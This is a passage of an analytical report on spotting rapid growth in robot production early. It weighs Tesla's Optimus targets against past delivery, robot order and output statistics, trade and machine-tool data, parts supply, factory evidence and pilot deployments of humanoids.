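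By August Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring, according to a report by the news site The Information that is summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla was keeping most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. The few working in its factories did specific, preprogrammed tasks in supervised areas, and none were the version Tesla intends to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

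Public counts probably missed most of this output. At 300 a week, Tesla would have built about 2,600 robots in August and September. That is four fifths of Counterpoint's third-quarter total for all makers outside the top four.

Tesla confirmed in its third-quarter update on 21 October that Optimus production had started. It called the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no production rate or yearly capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The missing capacity is informative because Tesla gave expected capacities for its battery-material plants at the same stage in the previous update. Tesla also said the robot's design and production methods could still change.

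*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a production line for a million robots a year. On the earnings call, Musk said he expects it to take at least a year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 a week. Deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the robot's AI, hands and durability, so that it doesn't wear out after a month of use. An Optimus engineer added that the custom gears were not yet reliable enough.

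Over two and a half years, the date for outside deliveries has moved back roughly as fast as time has passed:

| Date of statement | When other companies would get robots | Time left to wait |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2025 | 8 to 20 months |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 17 to 29 months |
| January 2025 | 2026 | 11 to 23 months |
| October 2026 | around the end of 2027 | about 14 months |

The latest date may be more reliable than the earlier ones because a factory is now making robots. Musk repeated much the same schedule in December, saying that large-scale production was possible around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

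### What 20,000 a week would mean

Twenty thousand robots a week is 1.04 million a year, or 1.7 times the 603,000 industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. If the robots could do factory work, this single plant in California would more than double world production of such robots. Taken at face value, Musk's schedule therefore already implies the first of the three yearly doublings that define the event to be detected, probably in 2028.

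To reach that rate from about 400 a week, Tesla would have to increase production fiftyfold. Doing so by the end of 2027 would mean doubling output every two and a half months. None of the wartime industries grew nearly that fast, but Tesla's own Model 3 is a better comparison for a new production line, which starts from almost nothing with much of its equipment already in place.

### The Model 3 comparison

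Musk wanted Tesla to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and 10,000 a week in 2018. Tesla reached 5,000 only in the summer of 2018, according to Fortune (2026). Its quarterly production reports from the time show how the increase went:

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Share of 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | 260 | 20 | 0.4% |
| October to December 2017 | 2,425 | 187 | 4% |
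| January to March 2018 | 9,766 | 751 | 15% |
| April to June 2018 | 28,578 | 2,198 | 44% |

Tesla averaged 4% of its production target in the last quarter of 2017, a shortfall that might reasonably have led observers to dismiss the plan. Production reached the target about six months later. Quarterly output grew more than a hundredfold in three quarters, so a fiftyfold rise in Optimus production in little more than a year isn't absurd.

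The higher target took much longer to reach. Tesla now says its Fremont factory can build more than 550,000 Model 3s and Model Ys a year combined, or about 10,600 a week, which is roughly the rate Musk had wanted for the Model 3 alone in 2018.

The robot will probably also be harder than the car. Musk told investors in mid-2026, according to a transcript published by AllMind, that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to mass-produce, because every part of it is new. Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its electric cars from existing suppliers, but for Optimus it has had to create the supply chain or make the parts itself. Tesla was also making the Model 3 for customers who had already paid deposits, and there was little doubt that a finished car would work.

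### Other makers

Two other American companies have announced large factories and shipped few robots. In September 2023 Agility Robotics announced a plant in Oregon that could eventually make more than 10,000 of its Digit humanoids a year. Omdia puts Agility's share of the 2025 market at 1%, or roughly 130 robots. Figure AI said in March 2025 that its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Omdia puts its share at 2%, or roughly 260 robots.

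These were statements about capacity, so neither company broke a promise. Agility had expected to make only hundreds of robots in the plant's first year. But treating the capacities as forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty or more. Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, has plans for a plant that could make 30,000 humanoids a year, which is also a capacity rather than a forecast.

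Chinese makers delivered far more. AgiBot shipped 5,168 humanoids in 2025, according to Omdia figures reported by TechNode (2026). Tesla had set itself almost the same target for that year. The six largest makers by shipments in Omdia's ranking were all Chinese, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange item.

UBTech, which is listed in Hong Kong, sold three full-size humanoids in 2024 and more than a thousand in 2025, and its shipments kept growing fast in 2026. Anyone who dismissed all rapid growth in this industry as publicity would have missed this increase.

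World humanoid shipments also grew much faster than Omdia had forecast in 2024. Anyone who discounted every optimistic statement about humanoids that year would have been right about Tesla but would have underestimated the industry's growth.

This is partly because the companies were making different products. Many of the Chinese robots went to laboratories, shows and reception desks, where a robot can be useful or entertaining without human-like hands. Tesla wants Optimus to do dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs around the clock. A company can increase production much sooner if its customers accept a simpler machine, but simpler machines contribute less to an industrial explosion.

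### How to discount a new target

A simple way to use a company's record is to work out what share of its past targets it delivered, then multiply the new target by that share:

expected output = announced output × past share delivered

The table gives the shares for Tesla, using Omdia's estimate as the low figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's as the high one. The 2026 row is a projection that assumes Tesla built about 500 robots before August and at least 300 a week from then on. The high figure also assumes that it reaches 1,000 a week by the end of December.

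| Target | Announced | Built or shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 plan for 2025 | 10,000 | 130 to 800 | 1% to 8% |
| March 2025 target for 2025 | 5,000 | 130 to 800 | 3% to 16% |
| March 2025 target for 2026 | 50,000 | 7,000 to 15,000 | 14% to 30% |

If Tesla again achieved 3% to 16% of its target, it would be making roughly 500 to 3,200 humanoids a week at the end of 2027 instead of 20,000. The low figure is about what it was already making in August 2026, so it is probably too pessimistic. Even the high figure is about 166,000 a year, a little more than a quarter of the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. That would be remarkable for one factory, but far short of a worldwide doubling.

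In January 2025, Electrek advised cutting all of Musk's numbers in half and adding a few years. Half of the 10,000 humanoids Tesla planned for 2025 is 5,000, which is still at least six times what it seems to have built.

Adding years to a production target may be more useful than only discounting the quantity, because a company that misses a target may still reach it later, as Tesla did with its first Model 3 target. Tesla started building the Model 3 in July 2017 and planned to reach 5,000 a week in about five months, but took almost twelve, or 2.4 times as long. If the 14 months between October 2026 and the end of 2027 stretch by the same factor, Optimus would reach 20,000 a week in mid-2029.

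Applying the robot's past delays to the current schedule gives a wider range. In April 2024, deliveries to outside customers were expected in 8 to 20 months. The current schedule puts them about 44 months after that forecast, or 2.2 to 5.5 times as long. If the remaining 14 months stretch by the same factors, deliveries would begin between 2029 and 2033.

These are rough calculations from very few cases. The two missed targets for 2025 count the same failure twice, and most of the evidence comes from one company with an unusually optimistic chief executive. The fractions of its targets that Tesla delivered don't apply to AgiBot or UBTech, since each company needs its own record. Even a poor record is more informative than none, though. This method can't discount a new company's first target, because the company has no record yet.

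### Why companies announce early

Investors are the most obvious audience for these targets. At the March 2025 meeting where Musk set the target of 5,000 robots, he also urged employees not to sell their Tesla shares. The share price had been falling steeply, and Fortune (2025) quotes the analyst Dan Ives praising the meeting as a much-needed step. Two months earlier, Musk had told investors that Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue. A company with falling sales has a strong reason to promote its next product with ambitious targets.

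Missing a production target has comparatively minor consequences. Tesla opens its earnings calls by warning that results could differ materially from its predictions. On the January 2025 call, Musk compared Tesla's humanoid project to designing a train, its tracks and its station at the same time, and asked how anyone could predict the arrival time. That uncertainty is a fair defence of a missed date, but it is also a reason not to announce one.

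Ambitious targets can also persuade suppliers to expand. A firm that makes precision gears won't build a new production line to supply 500 robots, but it might for 50,000. If the robot maker waits until it has proved that it can sell 50,000, the gears won't be ready. Announcing an ambitious target can therefore make it more likely to be met, and a target that looks dishonest to an investor may still be a sensible basis for buying parts. A hard goal may also speed up work inside the company, even when nobody expects to meet it.

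Companies also aim these targets at governments, since promising a large factory can help them get land, cheap loans or subsidies. Chinese cities care how their companies rank. The Shanghai Municipal Government celebrated AgiBot's first place in Omdia's ranking in *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and a Shenzhen government agency did the same for UBTech using a narrower definition of a humanoid.

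In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said that the country already had more than 150 humanoid makers and needed to prevent a flood of very similar products. Li added that new industries have to balance fast growth against the risk of a bubble.

Adding up companies' targets is especially misleading in an industry this crowded. If 150 companies each planned to make 10,000 robots a year, their plans would total 1.5 million, but many of them would be counting on the same customers. A bubble could also raise actual shipments for a year or two, while companies spent investors' money on building and buying robots, before shipments collapsed. Better evidence of delivery wouldn't prevent this false alarm, because the robots would have been delivered.

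### What announcements are still good for

Tesla's announcements have been wrong about how many robots it would make but right about where. Its January 2026 statement gave the location of the Optimus factory about half a year before the factory was making hundreds of robots a week. The site of the planned second factory, in Texas, is also known in advance. Tesla said construction of the building was well under way by mid-2026, and Electrek reported that production there would start around the summer of 2027. Observers who know a site can look for construction, equipment deliveries and job advertisements without trusting the company's numbers.

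An announcement is also more credible if the company gives something up for it. Announcing 50,000 robots for 2026 cost Tesla nothing, but ending production of two car models to clear space at Fremont was expensive and hard to reverse. Spending is a less clear sign. Tesla's capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier to $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that also paid for computing, batteries and car production. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company lowered its planned spending for the year from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Nobody outside Tesla can easily tell how much of the cut affects Optimus.

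Companies' statements about what is holding them back are often more reliable than their predictions of when they will fix it. Musk, for example, has little reason to exaggerate the problems with Optimus's hands. If Tesla stopped listing hands, gears and durability as problems and started including a yearly production capacity for Optimus in its written updates, that would be a stronger sign of rapid growth than another spoken target.

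Tesla intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its first Optimus robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy, because it has no large fleet of robots already collecting data, as it does with its cars. At 1,000 a week, building that many would take 10 to 20 weeks. Even if Tesla met its schedule, sales figures would show almost no robots during that time.

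## Orders, monthly output, trade and parts as faster signals

Trade associations and governments publish several kinds of robot data long before the annual survey comes out. Some of these data also record earlier steps in deployment, since a factory orders a robot months before using it and a parts maker has to expand before a robot maker can. But each series covers only part of the market, and many mix robots with other goods.

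| Series | What it counts | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American robot orders | Robots ordered by companies in the region | Quarterly | About a month |
| Japanese robot orders | Orders, output and shipments of association members | Quarterly | About three weeks |
| Chinese robot output | Robots made by all but the smallest industrial firms | Monthly, except January | About two weeks |
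| Chinese robot trade | Value of exports and imports | Monthly | Four to six weeks |
| Japanese machine-tool orders | Value of orders for machines that cut and shape metal | Monthly | Under two weeks |

### Robot orders in North America and Japan

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3) counts robot orders from companies in North America. *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (O'Shei, 2026) gives its figures for July to September 2026. Companies ordered 10,989 robots, 24.8% more than a year earlier. Orders from makers of car parts rose 90.4%, and those from semiconductor and electronics companies nearly doubled.

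Orders grew much more slowly in the first half of the year, up 2.0% to 17,995, according to I-Connect007. With the third quarter included, orders for the first nine months grew by about 10%. The third-quarter jump was about 2,200 robots, as many as Chinese factories install in a little over two days, and a few large projects could account for it. In August, A3's president, Jeff Burnstein, told a conference in Beijing that North American growth could not be called explosive, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国自动化促进协会主席谈北美机器人趋势*.

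A3 also seems to miss some robots, probably because some suppliers don't report to it. A3's *Robot Orders Accelerate in Q3 as Automation Becomes a Strategic Imperative* reports 8,806 orders in the third quarter of 2025, and orders over the first three quarters suggest about 35,000 for the year. But IFR's *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026) reports more than 38,000 installations in the United States alone.

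Japan's figures are a better guide to the world market, because Japanese makers export about four fifths of the robots they ship. *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), from the Japan Robot Association (JARA), reports that member companies received orders for 67,003 robots in the third quarter of 2026, up 36.1%, but shipped only 50,403, up 5.4%.

The ratio of orders to shipments rose from 1.03 a year earlier to 1.33. Unless customers cancelled, the makers' backlog grew by about 16,600 robots in three months. The makers will have to build more robots over the following quarters or keep customers waiting longer. Shipments that quarter were unremarkable, so in this case orders gave an earlier signal.

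But orders can exaggerate demand, because when deliveries slow down, buyers sometimes order from two suppliers and later cancel with one. The Japanese data also include machines that place components on circuit boards, which the IFR leaves out. According to JARA's *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績【会員ベース】*, those machines made up 12% of the robots exported but 48% of the value. Exports of robots for handling materials appear to have risen 30%, or about 2,300 robots. Exports with no known use fell by about 2,400 over the same period, so makers may simply have recorded a use for more of their robots.

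Buyers' purchasing plans come earlier than orders. 中财网's *物理AI迈入产业落地期 特斯拉量产+大脑突破双驱动* (2026), a summary of investment research, mentions a plan by the Chinese retailer JD.com to buy 3 million robots over five years. That is 600,000 a year, about the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025. A plan commits JD.com to very little, though, and many of the machines may be warehouse vehicles. The summary also mentions a 6.8 billion yuan tender by State Grid, China's main power grid operator. A tender is firmer evidence, but the number of robots depends on the unit price. The sum could buy 34,000 at 200,000 yuan each or 6,800 at a million yuan each.

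### Monthly output in China

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes the most useful fast series, because it is monthly and covers the country where most of the growth is. In the latest figures, which officials released on 16 November, output of industrial robots was 26% higher in October than a year earlier and 32.3% higher for January to October (王, 2026, *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*). If growth continues at that rate, Chinese factories will make just over a million industrial robots in 2026.

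The bureau surveys every industrial company with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million. A company selling robots at 100,000 yuan each would reach that threshold by selling 200 a year, so a maker large enough to matter is unlikely to stay below it for long. An output survey can also count robots that a company keeps for its own use.

Changes in the set of companies covered complicate comparisons between years. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* gives output of 773,074 industrial robots for 2025, up 28.0%, which implies about 604,000 for 2024. But TechNode's *China produces 76,300 industrial robots in September, up 28.3% y-o-y* (2025) reported that the 595,000 robots made in the first nine months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024, so the original 2024 figure must have been below 595,000. The bureau calculates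 growth for a set of companies that is as consistent as possible, so its published growth rates are safer to use than rates calculated from old totals.

The larger puzzle is that Chinese factories seem to make more than twice as many industrial robots as the IFR reports being installed in China.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots made in China (statistics bureau) | 604,000 | 773,000 | +28% |
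| Industrial robots installed in China (IFR) | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% |
| of which Chinese brands | about 170,000 | 195,000 | +15% |
| Made minus installed | 309,000 | 419,000 | +36% |

Exports explain part of the gap. Gasgoo's *China's Robot Exports Reach Nearly 20 Billion Yuan in First Five Months* reports that China exported about 70,000 industrial robots in January to May 2026. Customs values for the first quarter suggest that these robots were worth roughly $11,000 each. *出口商品技术指南* (2026), a guide from China's commerce ministry (商务部), puts robot exports for 2025 at $1.742 billion, which would be about 160,000 robots at that price.

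But imports widen the gap again, because the IFR counts imported robots as installations but the statistics bureau doesn't count them as Chinese output. China probably imported tens of thousands of robots in 2025, which leaves about 300,000 robots still unexplained.

Definitions probably explain much of the remainder. The Chinese category may include simple handling machines with fewer than three axes, or wheeled carriers, which the IFR does not count as industrial robots. Some output may also be counted twice. The bureau acknowledges that some company groups used to report the same output in more than one region, but says it has removed these duplicates. Duplicates would be harder to remove when one company makes an arm and another fits a welding torch to it and reports the result as its own product. Some robots may also be in warehouses, although makers couldn't keep adding hundreds of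 thousands to their stocks every year.

The last possibility, and the most important for early warning, is that the IFR's figures miss robots from Chinese makers outside the industry alliance. If all 300,000 unexplained robots were real industrial robots from non-members, the world would have installed about 900,000 in 2025, 50% more than the IFR counted. That is unlikely, but nobody outside the two organisations can rule out a smaller undercount without a list of the companies and machines each one counts.

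Despite the gap, the monthly series was a better guide to 2025 than the IFR's own forecast. In September 2025 the IFR thought growth of about 10% was achievable in China. Official output for that month was already up 28.3%, and Chinese installations eventually grew 20%. If Chinese installations again grow about 0.7 times as fast as output, they will rise by roughly 23% in 2026. That alone would lift world installations by about 13%, above the 9% the IFR expects. A ratio from a single year is weak evidence, but it can be checked against the IFR's report in September 2027.

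A monthly series would also reveal a real boom much sooner. If Chinese output followed the path in the earlier example, flat in 2026 and then doubling every year, output for September 2027 would be about 63% above a year earlier, roughly twice the growth rate of 2026. The bureau would publish that figure in mid-October 2027, eleven months before the IFR published its first alarming figure, a rise of 44%.

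### What customs data add

Customs officers in both the exporting and importing countries record robots that cross the border, which makes customs data harder to falsify than a national output figure. *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2026), from the Digital Economy Laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, compiles the Chinese records. It adds up trade under the customs codes for general industrial robots, collaborative robots (arms designed to work beside people), welding and painting robots, and robots that carry silicon wafers in chip plants.

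| January to November | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $993 million | $1,128 million |
| 2025 | $1,500 million | $1,253 million |

The 2024 figures come from 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室's *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2024). Jiang's *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter* reports that China became a net exporter of industrial robots for the first time in 2025. 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室 found that exports rose another 45.9% to $452 million in the first quarter of 2026. They rose only 9.7% in March, which shows how unreliable a single month can be.

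The figures for individual countries swing even more. In November 2025, Chinese robot exports to Algeria were $5.1 million, up 23,150% from about $22,000 a year earlier. An automatic alert based on percentage growth would have flagged this increase, which could have been equipment for a single factory.

Trade figures are good evidence of where factories outside China are adding robots. Vietnam was the largest buyer of Chinese robots in the first eleven months of 2025, at $169 million, nearly double the year before. But trade figures would miss a boom in which Chinese robots built more robots for use in China. Exports might even fall as makers kept more of their output at home.

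### Japanese machine-tool orders

Machine tools are lathes, milling machines, grinders and other equipment that cut and shape metal. Manufacturers use them to make robot gears and more machine tools, so a rapid expansion of industry would need many of them early on. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) publishes the value of its members' orders each month. Orders from abroad made up about three quarters of the total value in February 2026.

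These orders are already growing fast enough that this could be the start of a larger trend. 徳田 (2026), in *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念*, reports orders of ¥223.2 billion in September, 60% more than a year earlier and the highest since the series began in 1988. Year-on-year growth slowed to 42.5% in October, according to preliminary figures in dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026).

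AI is one cause, but much of that demand has nothing to do with robots. *2026年2月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について* (JMTBA, 2026) describes orders for machines to make backup power supplies, cooling pumps and bearings for AI data centres. *2026年5月分工作機械受注確報及び受注関連状況について* (JMTBA, 2026) reports that domestic orders in May from makers of aircraft, ships and other transport equipment were two and a half times their level a year earlier, partly because of defence work, and that orders from the car industry nearly doubled. *〈工作機械受注〉夏枯れかき消し絶好調継続､8月は前年比164.7％で過去2位の1978億円､外需は過去最高を更新* (宇都宮, 2026) does name robots among the new sources of demand, along with AI and semiconductors.

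Orders for other machinery show no comparable boom. trend's *Leichter Auftragsrückgang im deutschen Maschinenbau* (2026) reports that orders at German machinery makers fell 1% in October and grew 5% over the first ten months of the year. News On Japan's *Japan's Machinery Orders Fall for First Time in Two Months* reports that Japan's core machinery orders, a broad leading indicator of business investment, slipped 0.3% in September from the month before. If AI were setting off a general industrial expansion, orders should be rising quickly across more kinds of equipment and in more countries. The present pattern better fits a boom in data centres, chips and weapons.

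The series has also given a false alarm. Orders reached ¥182.9 billion in March 2018, a record that lasted eight years. World robot installations also reached a record in 2018, then fell 9% in 2019.

### The parts in a humanoid

Every powered joint in a humanoid needs a motor and a mechanism to gear it down. Rotating joints often use a strain-wave reducer, a compact gearbox built around a thin steel cup that flexes as it turns. Joints that push can use a planetary roller screw, which converts rotation into straight-line motion through a ring of threaded rollers. The motors contain rare-earth magnets, and each hand needs many tiny motors. The robot also carries a battery and computer chips.

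Designs differ, so any estimate of the parts needed depends on assumptions. Tesla's first Optimus prototype had 28 actuators (motors with their gearing) in its body. The table assumes that half use a reducer and half a roller screw. The battery size comes from the same prototype, and the figures for magnets and hand motors are round guesses.

| Part | Per robot | For a million robots a year | Other large users |
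|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave reducers | 14 | 14 million | Industrial arms, chip-making equipment |
| Roller screws | 14 | 14 million | Machine tools, aircraft |
| Rare-earth magnets | 3 kg | 3,000 tonnes | Electric cars, wind turbines |
| Small hand motors | 40 | 40 million | Medical devices, drones |
| Batteries | 2.3 kWh | 2.3 GWh | Electric cars |

Reducers give the clearest signal. Leaderdrive, a listed maker in Suzhou, planned in a 2022 share offering to add capacity for a million strain-wave reducers a year. At 14 per robot, that is enough for about 71,000 humanoids, more than Counterpoint's worldwide forecast of just over 50,000 for 2026. The same capacity could instead supply about 167,000 six-joint industrial arms. An expansion of this size therefore doesn't yet indicate an explosion, or show which kind of robot the reducers are for.

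At 14 reducers per robot, Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week would require 14.6 million reducers a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world supply would cover about 500,000 humanoids, or 7 million reducers. One factory in California would therefore need about twice the current world supply. Suppliers could hardly prepare for that without new buildings, machines and large orders, and their investors would want to know about these.

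Quarterly results from two listed Japanese suppliers could help distinguish growth in humanoids from growth in industrial arms. Harmonic Drive Systems specialises in small strain-wave gears, while Nabtesco makes larger reducers for the heavy joints of industrial arms. If orders for strain-wave gears rose much faster than orders for the larger reducers, humanoids would be a plausible cause, but so would a boom in chip-making equipment, which also uses strain-wave gears. Neither company's results would include gears that Tesla designed and made for itself.

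Roller screws are difficult to make because a machine has to grind the threads very precisely. Suppose that grinding all the threads in one screw takes two hours and that a grinder runs 6,000 hours a year. It could then finish 3,000 screws a year, enough for about 214 robots at 14 screws each, and a million robots a year would take nearly 4,700 grinders. The Chinese statistics bureau counted about 870,000 metal-cutting machine tools made in 2025, so the extra grinders would be about half a percent of that, too few to make a visible difference to the total. Their makers would notice, though, since thread grinding is a small specialty. Orders for thread grinders would therefore be a more useful sign of humanoid production than the published machine-tool totals, which don't show them separately.

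Magnets are a weaker signal because cars use so many. If an electric car needs 1.5 kilograms, a million humanoids would need as much magnet material as 2 million cars. China made 16.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2025, about 3.3 million more than the year before. Ordinary growth in car production could easily hide the magnet demand from the first million humanoids. A government that controls magnet exports would know more, since it can ask each foreign buyer what the magnets are for.

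Battery demand is almost useless for tracking humanoid production, because a million robots would need only 2.3 gigawatt-hours, enough for fewer than 40,000 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour packs. Chip demand is no better, because data centres and carmakers buy far more chips. Hands may be the part most specific to humanoids, as few other products need twenty or so small motors in a space the size of a palm. But robot makers often build their own hands, so an outsider would have to look for orders of the motors, sensors and tiny screws inside them.

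### Seeing the factories

A company that intends to make a million robots a year also needs somewhere to make them. A new plant leaves evidence at several stages before it produces anything:

| Evidence | When it becomes visible | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental and building permits | Before construction starts | Location and floor area, sometimes planned output |
| Site clearing and the building's frame | During construction | That the company is spending money |
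| Grid connection and equipment orders | During construction | Roughly what the plant will do |
| Hiring of line workers and technicians | The last few months | That production is close |

Permits can give enough warning to act on in the West, where a plant takes two years or more to build. They give much less in China, where construction can take as little as six to nine months. An observer who checked satellite images every three months could lose between a third and half of that time before noticing that construction had started. This makes Chinese environmental assessments worth reading. Authorities publish them for many projects, and they often list the planned output and main equipment.

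A large building is ambiguous evidence because, from above, a humanoid robot factory looks like a battery plant or a warehouse. Even a correctly identified factory shows only production capacity, not actual output.

Converting an existing factory is harder for outsiders to detect than building a new one. The walls and power lines are already there, so satellite images show little change. The best evidence is that the factory stops making its old product. Tesla's announcement that it would end two car models gave outsiders about seven months' warning before its Fremont factory produced a substantial number of robots. In the United States, large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, but a company that retrains its car workers to build robots would not have to give this notice.

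Tooling may be the best evidence of a conversion. Before mass production, a company orders moulds, dies and fixtures for its own parts, and these are expensive and useless for anything else. A toolmaker would therefore know the shape of a robot's parts months before the robot went on sale. Confidentiality agreements usually keep that information private, but a sudden rise in tooling prices and waiting times would be harder to hide.

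The main weakness of factory evidence is that each plant needs separate investigation. That is practical when only a handful of companies matter, but China alone has more than 150 humanoid makers. An observer would do better to follow only the few plants designed to make at least 100,000 robots a year.

### What governments collect and what they could require

Governments can get information that associations can't, because they can compel companies to answer. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into imports of robotics and industrial machinery. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The investigation covers machine tools as well as robots, and examines how much American industry needs, how much it can make and how far it depends on a few foreign suppliers.

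Those questions would also be useful for an early-warning system, but the investigation collects answers only once, to set trade policy. The department could ask them regularly, because the Defense Production Act already lets it require companies to answer surveys about the country's industrial base. In September 2024 it proposed using that law to make AI developers report large training runs every quarter. A similar rule for robot factories would need little new legal authority, although companies would object to the cost and to the risk of leaks.

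China could learn more with less effort, because its statistics bureau already surveys robot makers every month and its 2026 tariff schedule has a separate line for "intelligent bionic robots". Gasgoo reports exports of more than 8,000 such robots in the first five months of the year. The category may include four-legged machines as well as humanoids, so the total is only an upper limit on humanoid exports.

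A registration scheme would go further. If every humanoid received a unique code in the factory and owners had to register their robots, officials could count robots that makers never sold. They could also see which robots had moved from a showroom to an assembly line and how many had been scrapped. The codes could also help with recalls and accident investigations, which would give a government a reason to introduce the scheme beyond collecting statistics. People outside China could use the totals only if China published them.

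The most useful reporting duty would cover captive use. A government could require large makers to report each month how many robots each plant made, how many were sold and how many the company kept for its own use. Officials could check these figures against parts purchases. If a company reported making 20,000 humanoids in a year but bought 2.2 million reducers, enough for about 157,000 robots at 14 each, it would have to explain where the other reducers went. The check would fail if the company made its own reducers, unless the duty also covered its parts plants.

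Companies could still understate their numbers by exploiting definitions. A maker might ship robots as kits and assemble them elsewhere, or call a two-armed machine on wheels a "mobile workstation". Annual reporting would also be too infrequent, because a fleet that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold between reports. Reporting rules would need to cover any machine with powered arms that does factory or warehouse work, and require monthly figures.

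A state has more ways to hide robot deployment than a company does. It could exempt military plants from reporting, delay a monthly release or stop publishing a series. Other countries would still have their own customs records, satellite images and reports from foreign parts suppliers. These would probably reveal a large programme that depended on imports, but a country that made its own gears, magnets and machine tools could hide much more. China comes closest to this today. If the monthly robot figures stopped without explanation, that would be a warning, though a vague one, since governments also stop publishing data that are merely embarrassing.

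States may guard data on how robots work more closely than data on how many there are. Wessling (2026) reports that Chinese regulators blocked SoftBank's $5.4 billion acquisition of ABB Robotics because they feared that data from robots would go overseas and be used to train AI. Operating logs from factory robots would show which tasks the robots had mastered and how often a person had to step in. A government that blocks a deal of this size to keep such data in the country is unlikely to share it with an international warning system.

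## How much work deployed robots do

Outsiders rarely see the operating logs needed to measure how much work each robot does. Most of the public evidence comes from companies describing a few deployments of their own machines. These accounts are selective, but some include enough numbers for a rough estimate of the work done by a robot counted in the statistics.

### Two humanoids at BMW

The best-documented case is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month pilot in which Figure 02 humanoids placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for ordinary industrial arms to weld. The robots worked 10-hour weekday shifts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. The pilot used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025).

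Figure published its targets but not how close the robots came to them. The robots were supposed to complete each cycle, in which they loaded three parts, in 84 seconds or less, load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and work a full shift without anyone needing to pause or reset them. Figure reported that the forearm was the robot component that failed most often.

Loading 90,000 parts takes 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged roughly one cycle per 150 seconds of running time. They may have moved at the target speed and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line or for help. A person working full-time for eleven months, or about 1,700 hours, would have completed almost 73,000 cycles at the 84-second pace. By that measure, the two robots together did about 40% of one person's work, before subtracting the time people spent helping them. The pilot included months of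 testing, so the robots probably did better towards the end.

BMW was satisfied enough with the pilot to continue with the newer Figure 03, which will take unsorted parts from large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka writes for the company that the pilot showed humanoids can safely do precise, repeatable work under real production conditions. That is a good sign for the technology, but BMW doesn't claim that the robots were cheaper than people.

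### Digit in a warehouse

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, moves totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia. It lifts them off wheeled robots, puts them on conveyors and stacks them. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* presents that total as proof that the robot is past the novelty stage. Robotics & Automation News reported the figure in November 2025.

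New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) counts that total from the signing of the contract in June 2024, about 370 weekdays earlier, so the average is roughly 270 totes a day. A person who takes 15 to 30 seconds to move a tote could do this in one to two hours. The robots may have started slowly and worked much faster later. The average also covers more than one robot, though nobody outside the companies knows how many. Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* mentions only a "small fleet".

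The tracker also lists a Digit deployment from March 2026 at a factory in Cheraw, South Carolina, where Schaeffler makes bearing components. Robots need bearings, so robots in a plant like this might one day help to build other robots. But according to the tracker, the GXO warehouse is the only site with verified high throughput.

### Google DeepMind's test at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this type. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports on a proof of concept at Mercedes plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids sorted loose metal brackets into containers and succeeded 96% of the time.

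DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the production line was moving (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). The number of trials matters because a robot that succeeded 24 times out of 25 would also score 96%, but its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to almost 100%. With 480 successes out of 500, the range would be only about 94% to 98%.

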